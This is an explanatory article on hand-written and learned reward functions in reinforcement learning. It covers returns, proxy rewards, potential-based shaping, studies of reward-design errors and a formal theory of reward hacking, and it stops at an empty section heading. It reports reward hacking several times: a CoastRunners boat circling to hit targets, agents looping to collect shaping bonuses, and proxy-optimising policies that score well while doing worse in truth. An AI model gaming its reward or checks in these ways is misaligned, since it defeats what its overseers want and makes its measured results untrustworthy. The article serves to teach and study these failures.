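# Hand-Written Rewards and Rewards Learned from Choices in Reinforcement Learning

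## What a reward function does and what makes one better than another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. An engineer can write it in code for a particular task. A computer can fit it to records of people's choices, such as which of two robot runs a person preferred. An agent can also search among candidate reward functions for one that helps it do a fixed task better.

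### States, actions and returns

For example, a robot might carry parcels from the mail room of an office building to people's desks. Its *state* is its current situation, including where it is, how full its battery is and whether it is holding a parcel. An *action* is something it can do next, such as rolling forward, waiting or calling the lift. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run from the mail room to a desk.

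The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards counted for less. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here τ is the trajectory, r is the reward at each step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the robot loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for the step on which it hands over a parcel.

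| Step | What happens | Reward | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rolls to the lift | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Rides up | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | Hands over the parcel | +10 | 0.81 | +8.1 |

The return is 6.2. If the robot takes one extra step before the handover, the return falls to 4.58 because the robot incurs another penalty and receives the 10 points later.

Chance affects every run, so training aims to maximize the *expected* return, the average over all the runs that a policy might produce. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that any such score ranks all possible policies from best to worst, and that a different score generally gives a different ranking. If the ranking is wrong, even a perfect learning algorithm will only find the policy at the top of that ranking.

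### True reward, proxy reward and task metric

Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, distinguishes between supplying a reward signal and learning efficiently from one that already exists. Usually a person supplies the signal by programming the reward function by hand. For the board game Go, this takes one line of code that gives zero on every move, +1 for a win, and −1 for a loss. Mathewson notes that even for Go, someone had to choose a computable definition of winning, because rule sets disagree in rare cases.

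A delivery robot has no rule book. Its owners want it to deliver parcels, keep out of people's way, leave the fire doors clear and not startle visitors, and they would think of more if asked. The *true reward* is the function that would express all of this exactly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that in practice this function is too complex to write down, so the agent optimizes a *proxy reward*, which only approximates it. (They attach rewards to whole outcomes rather than single steps, but the distinction between true and proxy rewards is the same.) In one of their examples, a program maintains a company's software. Its proxy might be the number of tests the code passes, the output of a model fitted to human ratings, or a combination of the two.

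A reward learned from people is therefore still a proxy for the true reward, so *Correlated Proxies* (2024) puts learned and hand-specified reward functions in the same class. Both kinds allow *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets a high proxy reward but a low true reward.

The *task metric* is the measure by which the designer judges whether the agent did the task well, and it need not be the reward used in training. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, define it as a function that assigns a number to each trajectory. Their test case is a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. A training reward for the same world can also give points for drinking, although drinking does not directly add to the count.

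In that grid world, the metric is correct because the experimenters define it as correct, but a metric can be as incomplete as a proxy reward. For the parcel robot, the metric might be the number of on-time deliveries each day, which is easy to count but leaves out the startled visitors.

### One function, two roles

In the grid world, the reward function does more than describe the task. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, Sorg (2011) observes that in standard practice people use one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its behaviour through the learning algorithm. Sorg proposes allowing a separate function for each purpose. The designer's reward defines success, while the agent's reward is the one the learning algorithm uses, which the designer is free to choose for its effects.

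A reward that differs from the designer's goal can help a program learn faster. In chess, a designer who cares only about winning could reward only wins, but then the program would get feedback just once per game. Adding points for capturing the opposing queen would give it more to learn from, even though capturing queens is not the designer's goal. Mathewson reports that in OpenAI's work on the video game Dota, an agent with a reward based only on winning and losing trained about ten times more slowly than with the designers' richer mix of signals. Its progress also stalled for a while in the middle of training.

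Sorg attributes the benefit to the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would do best by pursuing the designer's reward directly. Real agents plan only a few steps ahead, model parts of their surroundings badly and have limited time to learn, so a different reward can lead them to better results by the designer's own standard.

### Three ways to be better

Suppose the robot's engineers want a better reward than 10 points per delivery and minus 1 per step. "Better" can mean three things, and improving the reward in one sense can make it worse in another.

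One reward function can be better than another because it is closer to what the designer wants. The trained robot saves time by pushing through the crowd at the lift, but the building manager would rather it waited. A penalty for passing within half a metre of a person brings the proxy reward closer to the true reward, which is an improvement even if the robot makes fewer on-time deliveries.

It is difficult to measure how well a proxy reward function fits the interests of the people it affects, and Knox and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had found no research on how to do so. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers one measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a candidate reward function with a person's ranking of trajectories. The study tested the measure with 11 practitioners, but the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task metric, so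 the study did not test the harder step of getting a ranking from a person.

Rewards that agree on ordinary behaviour may also stop agreeing during training. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as a function that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some existing policy, and shows that optimizing the proxy can break the correlation. Among robots that drive at walking pace, quicker deliveries and contented staff may well go together, but training then raises the speed until they no longer do.

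One reward function can be better than another because it helps a particular learner do better on the same task metric. At the start of training, the robot moves more or less at random and almost never completes a delivery, so nearly every trajectory scores equally badly and the robot has little to learn from. The engineers add 1 point for entering the lift with a parcel, without changing what they consider a good delivery. The robot now learns the route sooner and, after the same amount of training, makes more deliveries on time.

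This kind of improvement depends on the learner as well as the reward function. A robot that already has a floor plan and a route planner gains nothing from the lift bonus, and might ride up and down to collect it. Booth and colleagues tested this in their grid world with candidates from a pool of 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the candidates by how well the resulting agents did on the metric, then changed the learning algorithm or its settings and ranked them again. The rankings were largely uncorrelated. This is more striking because the environment was so simple, which left little room for a reward function to suit one learner and not another.

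**A better reward function is still right in settings that nobody foresaw.** Suppose the company sends the robot to a second building, where the cleaners wash the lobby every morning. The reward function has no term for wet floors, because the first building never had any. In the first building, a reward function with a penalty for driving on wet floors would have produced the same behaviour as one without it, so testing there could not have told them apart.

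In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the designer chooses a proxy reward for an *intended* environment, hoping that the behaviour it produces there will score well by the true reward. The follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), reasons that a proxy is evidence of what counts as good behaviour in the training environment, and that the same proxy can cause problems elsewhere. More care by the designer may not prevent this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, each of several environments has a correct reward function but no single function is correct in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions.

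The lift bonus shows how these meanings conflict. It speeds up learning in a tall building, but in a building where most of the desks are on the ground floor, it rewards the robot for going the wrong way.

### What a search can find and what people must supply

An agent that has a task metric can search for a more useful reward function by itself. It trains with each candidate for a while, measures the result by the metric, and keeps the best. Sorg calls this problem of finding the best candidate the optimal reward problem. Engineers often do the same search by hand. Once the metric is in place, neither approach requires a person to answer questions.

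The search cannot correct a flawed metric, though. If the metric counts only on-time deliveries, and a reward function that makes the robot barge through crowds increases that count, the search will favor that function. Sorg's dissertation explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences. It sets aside as a separate problem the case of a driving agent that uses the hard shoulder because no one thought to forbid it.

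Coming closer to what the designer wants takes information of another kind. Marklund and colleagues model it as a message. The designer encodes something about the true reward in a message of fixed length, and the agent builds its proxy from the message. The proxy can then depend on the true reward only through what the message contains. They prove that

$$k \geq I(r^{*};\hat{r})$$

where k is the length of the message in bits and the right-hand side, the mutual information, measures how much the proxy r̂ reveals about the true reward r*. A hundred yes-or-no answers from the building manager can therefore convey at most a hundred bits about what the manager wants, however clever the robot is. The inequality sets a minimum, and many messages will carry far less than their length allows.

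The robot could learn every corridor of the building without finding out whether the receptionist minds being overtaken. It can learn that only from what somebody says or does. Handling unforeseen settings therefore takes both computation and human judgment. A simulator can generate a thousand lobbies and flag the ones where two plausible reward functions lead to different behaviour, but someone still has to judge which behaviour is right.

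### Goals that a reward function can express

All of this assumes that a stream of single numbers can express what a person wants. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated the assumption as the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and list five conditions:

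- *Completeness*: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Independence*: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble with B in its place.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

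The first four conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice, and they are enough for a reward that may depend on the entire history. With the fifth, the reward can depend on the latest step alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. They also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

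Some reasonable goals fail the test. One example is to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging less than one near-miss a day. This goal can violate independence and continuity because mixing two plans may move the average across the limit.

Abel and colleagues give a simpler case. An agent moves between two states, has the same two actions in each, and must use a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this, and both are acceptable. A reward that depends only on the current state and action would have to make both optimal. But then both actions would be equally good in each state, so using the same action twice would also be optimal, which the task forbids. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth condition, which allows the first step to scale the preference about what comes next but not to reverse it. In this task, the first step can reverse it.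 Enlarging the state to record which action the agent chose earlier fixes the problem.

These limits are often manageable. For small, fully described environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Its input must specify which policies or trajectories are acceptable, or which are better than others. For the parcel robot, the manager would have to judge every way a day in the building could go, and has never made most of those judgements.

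## How engineers write rewards by hand, and how often they get them wrong

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand picks a few things to measure and gives each one a weight. She relies on the total to rank every way a day in the building could go, including those nobody has thought about.

### List, weight, train, watch, adjust

The things an engineer measures are the *attributes* of the reward function. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, driving time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Each attribute needs a formula, and the obvious formula can be wrong. For example, an engineer could define progress as the share of the route covered. But then a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as a car that completes half its trips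 and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

Next, the engineer usually multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. The weights act as exchange rates between attributes that have no common unit. Isele and colleagues published a simple example in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. The penalty for a collision therefore equals the penalty for 200 seconds of waiting.

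The engineer then picks a learning algorithm, trains an agent and watches what it does. If the behaviour isn't right, the engineer changes the reward function and starts again. Knox describes this loop in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design. Most people work this way. Eight of the research teams in the driving survey told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

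Watching the agent does catch the worst mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular failures in the driving papers, perhaps because the engineers had seen such failures during testing and adjusted the reward to prevent them. But the engineer sees only what one learning algorithm does, after a certain amount of training, in the situations she happens to test. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent longer than the ones they watched while tuning, which gives it more time to learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

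### How a progress bonus can reward going in circles

When an agent learns too slowly, engineers may be tempted to add points for steps that look helpful, such as entering the lift with a parcel. This is called *reward shaping*. It is especially tempting in driving, where much of what matters, such as whether the car arrived, becomes clear only at the end of the trip. Two standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcomes they want and not their own ideas about how the agent should get there.

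Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small example of what can go wrong. An agent on a bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last one. Each move costs 1 point, except that the final move to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the next position in the row. Suppose that the agent starts at the first position and that later rewards count in full:

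| Behaviour | No bonus | +3 for moving forward | +3 for moving forward, −3 for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move forward and one move back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus in the middle column, the agent gains a net point each time it moves forward and back. After 107 repetitions, it has more points than an agent that rides straight to the goal, and it can keep going. In the last column, the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move back, so an agent that goes back and forth loses the same number of points as it did without the bonus.

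Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The best-known case of circling comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The researchers used the game's score as the reward rather than writing one, because they assumed it would reflect this goal. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared.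 It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this, but did not report testing the idea.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Taking away points for moving back works because the bonus then depends only on where a move starts and ends. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential function*, Φ, which assigns a number to each state, for example a higher number the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping bonus is

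$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and it has to pay the gain back if it returns.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a run of three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

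The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens in a run of any length. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state where a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. Shaping then changes every policy's expected return from that starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies, including which one is best, does not change.

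If the potential were not zero at the end, some of it would remain in the total, and a run that ended in a bad place with a high potential could score higher than one that ended well. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this leftover potential could change the optimal policy. The classical proof also assumes that the potential function stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many current systems revise their guidance during training, so the proof does not automatically cover them.

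Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing further about the environment, no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how much return each action will bring.

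A hint can still be a bad one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of lava that ends the run. The agents could see only the squares near them. The researchers tried bonuses based on the straight-line distance to the goal and on the length of the shortest open path. Each setting had ten training runs, and with the larger of two fields of view, the agents reached the goal this often at the end of training:

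| Bonus | Wall | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Straight-line distance, no charge for moving away | 0% | 0% |
| Straight-line distance, safe form | 97% | 61% |
| Shortest path, safe form | 98% | 93% |

With no penalty for moving away, none of the 20 runs learned the task, and the agents moved in loops in almost every test. Discounting did not prevent this. Each trip back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including turns, and earned about 0.118 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating that forever is worth about 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or 2 points, while reaching the goal earns at most 1 point.

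The safe form stopped agents from gaining reward by circling, but it helped only when the distance measure led them to the gap. It also made early training more dangerous. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of the runs with the safe straight-line bonus ended in lava, compared with 23% of the runs without shaping. The potential was negative away from the goal and zero wherever a run ended, including in the lava, so an agent halfway to the goal got an immediate bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. The bonuses added up to the same total over a whole run either way, so dying was never the best policy, but agents early in training had not yet learned this.

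### Thirty experts and a four-number reward

Booth and colleagues used their food-and-water grid world, called Hungry Thirsty, to test how well people design rewards by trial and error. The food is in one corner and the water in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food, and it is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty, it cannot eat until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

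A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues ranked their pool of 5,196 such functions, changing one setting at a time to measure how well the order held. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave 0.11.

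The discount factor helps define the best policy, so changing it can be expected to alter the ranking of reward functions somewhat. The learning rate does not affect which policy is best, yet changing it altered the ranking about as much. The metric covered the whole of training, so a reward function could fall in the ranking just because the agent learned more slowly with it, which matters to an engineer with a limited training budget.

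The same reward function could produce very different results with different discount factors. One function gave −1 in every state except the one where the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, which earned 0.1. Agents trained on it spent between 87,000 and 102,000 steps not hungry during training when the discount factor was 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

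The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing a near-optimal policy for it, rather than relying on the participant's trained agent. They then compared that policy's score on the metric with the score of the policy that the metric itself would produce. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants had submitted a reward that passed, but only 47% had when the food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53% had written rewards that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learning algorithm would have learned the wrong behaviour in that layout. Booth and colleagues see this as support for treating a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as an exact statement of it.

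Many participants had also *overfitted* their reward, meaning they had tuned it to one learning algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. Of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, Booth and colleagues found that 15 (68%) had overfitted. They used a fairly low threshold, counting anyone who had an earlier attempt that beat the final choice by 20,000 steps, or 2% of all training steps, with any one of three standard algorithms. But some gaps were much larger. One participant tried a reward function that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger under one of these algorithms, then submitted another that produced about 1,000.

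### Why scoring each state by how good it looks goes wrong

The most common mistake was easy to make. Of the 30 participants, 83% said something to the effect that they were ranking the states from best to worst and giving each a number to match. Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The resulting reward looks sensible next to the one that simply copies the metric:

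| State | Reward that copies the metric | Participant 25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

But the best policy under participant 25's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. A learning algorithm maximizes the total over the whole episode, and an agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 points on almost every step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. If the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps on average before thirst returns, earning 1 point per step instead of 0.3, a gain of about 7 points. Then it has to walk back hungry and thirsty, which earns 1.3 points less per step than staying at the water, or nearly 12 points less in all, so the trip lowers its total. With the reward that copies the metric, drinking earns nothing by itself,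 so the agent has to go and eat.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time, and recognizing this did not always prevent mistakes. Participant 23 remarked that giving points for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water, but then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state. The function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

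### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Mistakes like these also appear in published research. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten in detail and often wrote to the researchers, because only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the other details that define the task.

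At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. The cars earned points for overtaking or lost them for straying from the middle of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. These incentives can be bad in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe in the way that Ng and colleagues had described.

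Knox and colleagues then compared a drive in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. People would presumably prefer that the car stay parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the drive that ended in a crash higher.

One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earned 1 point for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on a one-kilometre route, it would collect 500 points for distance before the crash and 3 for picking up speed. It would lose 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. The drive that ended in a crash scored 501, while staying parked scored 0. All seven of these reward functions included shaping, and the two that scored staying parked higher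 did not. Nine is a small sample, but the calculations show that a car earning points for progress or speed along the way can collect far more than it loses by crashing.

### How much risk a reward function accepts

The two reward functions that passed this test could still accept far too much risk. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*: the chance of success at which setting out has exactly the same expected return as staying parked. If p is the chance of a successful trip and 1 − p the chance of a crash, the indifference point satisfies

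$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where G is the return. The intersection reward from Isele and colleagues, one of the two that passed, makes a convenient example. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 time steps.

- A successful crossing costs 0.2 points for time and earns 1 point at the end, so its return is 0.8.
- A crash halfway costs 0.1 points for time and 10 for the collision, so its return is −10.1.
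- Staying parked until the 20-second limit costs 1 point, so its return is −1.

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} \approx 0.83$$

At this point, the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, and a crash happens halfway through one, so the car covers about 0.11 kilometres per collision. Any policy that drives further than that between crashes scores better than staying parked.

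The other reward function that passed was stricter. Its indifference point was about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with American accident statistics, including a rough estimate for 16- and 17-year-olds driving while legally drunk. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers. According to the version of the study published in 2023, even the strictest would favour driving under a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as they do.

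These calculations depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and the statistics for human drivers include only collisions reported to the police. Errors in these would have to be enormous to account for a 2,000-fold gap. The researchers also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

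A designer might deliberately set a low crash penalty because the agent crashes constantly at the start of training, and a high penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that the right penalty would then depend on how well the agent currently drives, while the definition of good driving should not. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves.

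### What a simple reward can get right

Neither study shows that hand-written rewards usually fail in finished products. The driving papers described research prototypes, and many of them tested learning methods in simulators. Knox and colleagues call the work excellent in many respects and say they do not mean to condemn it. Booth and colleagues gave people an hour to work on an unfamiliar problem in one toy world. On the smaller grid, 10 of the 18 participants wrote a reward function that worked even in the hard layout.

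In Hungry Thirsty, a simple reward that copies the metric, with 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, encodes the task correctly in every layout. Every learning algorithm available to the participants could learn from it. For two of the four algorithms that Booth and colleagues compared, it outperformed all 106 other reward functions they tested. Even so, 97% of the participants added unnecessary shaping.

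In his lecture, Knox recommends reward functions whose total, the return, has a plain meaning. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its return is the negative of the time it took. If it gets 1 point for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its chance of winning. But if it gets 1 point for every step towards the goal, its return is the number of such steps, which it can increase by never arriving.

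Knox advises starting with the fewest outcomes that distinguish success from failure, then adjusting their weights until the reward function ranks whole outcomes, including gambles between them, as the designer would. If the agent needs help to learn, the designer can add a shaping reward as a separate function and track the total of each during training. If the shaped total rises while the original one falls, the shaping is making the agent worse at the original task. Knox offers this as a sketch, since the field has no validated best practices yet, and adds that it may not be enough when the learning system cannot measure some outcomes people care about.

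## Why a fixed reward fails in open-ended environments

A reward of 1 point for each step without hunger works in a grid world with one source of food and one of water. Critics of hand-written rewards doubt that anyone can write an equivalent reward for a kitchen, a road network or a company's software. Some worry about how much work engineers will have to do, and others about what the agents will do.

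The worry about labour comes from robotics. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, point out that many recent successes with robots trained in simulation used the same general-purpose learning algorithm, but engineers still have to prepare each task by hand. Besides writing the reward, they decide what the robot senses, how its outputs drive the motors, and where each run starts and ends. Park and colleagues undid these choices one at a time in some standard simulated tasks. Without its shaped reward, a robot hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0. A humanoid's score fell from 7,554 to 5,237 without its shaped reward, but to 67 without its engineered actions and to 0 without its engineered observations. A better source of rewards would therefore save only part of the labour.

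The worry about behaviour goes deeper, because more labour might not fix it. It rests on four premises:

1. Designers cannot write down the true reward for an open-ended task, so the agent trains on a proxy.
2. Every proxy ranks some worse policy above a better one.
3. More capable agents are more likely to find the policies that the proxy overrates.
4. An open-ended environment contains too many such policies for designers to find and rule out in advance.

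If all four hold, a reward function that never changes will eventually produce behaviour its designer would reject, as agents become more capable.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its owners may want to improve users' well-being, but well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or viewing time as a proxy. A proxy can also measure the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

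### Four things that "chaotic" can mean

Park and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a photograph of an overloaded, disorganized dishwasher, which they call chaotic. People use "chaotic" to describe several problems, not all of which are with the reward.

A chaotic environment may contain too many situations to list. Engineers can simulate one loaded dishwasher, but they cannot model every way that people load one. A hand-written reward can still work here, because "every dish is clean, whole and in its cupboard" applies to any load. The number of situations becomes a problem when many of them must be judged individually.

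Small causes may have large effects, as when a fork caught in a rack brings down a stack of plates. This makes outcomes hard to predict, but a broken plate is equally bad whether or not anyone foresaw it, so the danger lies in the agent's model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls it *model exploitation* when one policy scores higher than another under the agent's model but lower in the real environment. Improving the reward would not help, because an agent with a perfect reward function can still choose the worse policy.

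Conditions may change after the designer has finished the reward function, as when the parcel robot moves to the building with wet floors. The function then leaves out something that matters in the new conditions. Abel and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, no single reward function can cover every environment.

Other people may also react to the agent. Suppose the office staff discover that the parcel robot loses points for passing within half a metre of anyone. They can then keep it out of the lift by standing near the door. The penalty is unchanged, but it no longer has the effect that the engineers tested. Pan and colleagues describe a related risk in a simulated epidemic, where an agent set the rules on social distancing. When the reward had no term for political backlash, an agent with a large network tightened the rules before the public could see clear signs of infection. In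 a real city, this might provoke unrest.

### Why almost every proxy misranks something

Premise 2 has a mathematical proof. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. If one function is the proxy and the other is the true reward, an agent can then improve by the proxy while getting worse in truth.

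One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. One proxy reward gives 1 point for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms, and another gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom.

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Attic proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
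| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic, on a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner prefers. The attic-and-bedroom proxy never reverses the owner's ranking if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. But if the robot can also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, the proxy ranks this above always cleaning the kitchen, although the owner would get half as much from it on average.

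Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If the agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, two reward functions are safe from hacking only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return. (The paper's abstract leaves out the case of identical rankings.)

The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

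$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

F is the policy's *visit count*, or how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counted for less. Suppose only two of these counts can vary, so that every policy is a point on a flat board. A reward function tilts the board, and a policy's return is its height. A second reward function with a different ranking tilts the board in another direction. From any point not on the board's edge, some step goes uphill on one tilt and downhill on the other. Because the agent can adjust each probability slightly, that step leads to another policy it could follow.

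Skalse and colleagues prove that when only a finite list of policies is considered, such as all those without randomness in a finite world, every true reward has some safe, non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently. The policies are then isolated points, so the designer can change the reward slightly without reversing the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward function can only rise, fall or stay flat, so any non-trivial function with a different ranking must reverse the order. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are almost free of randomness, does not help, because both sets still leave room to change a policy in every direction.

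Such a proxy may be hard to find. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which allows four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of the 12, a designer simplifying the reward can tie only one of the six pairs of policies without making all four equal.

The theorem does not measure how much harm a proxy does. A single reversal makes a pair of functions hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is arguably too strict, because it counts excellent policies that the proxy underrates, even if the agent is as unlikely to find them as it is to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from the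 work on correlated proxies. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as the one already in use.

### What happened when agents became more capable

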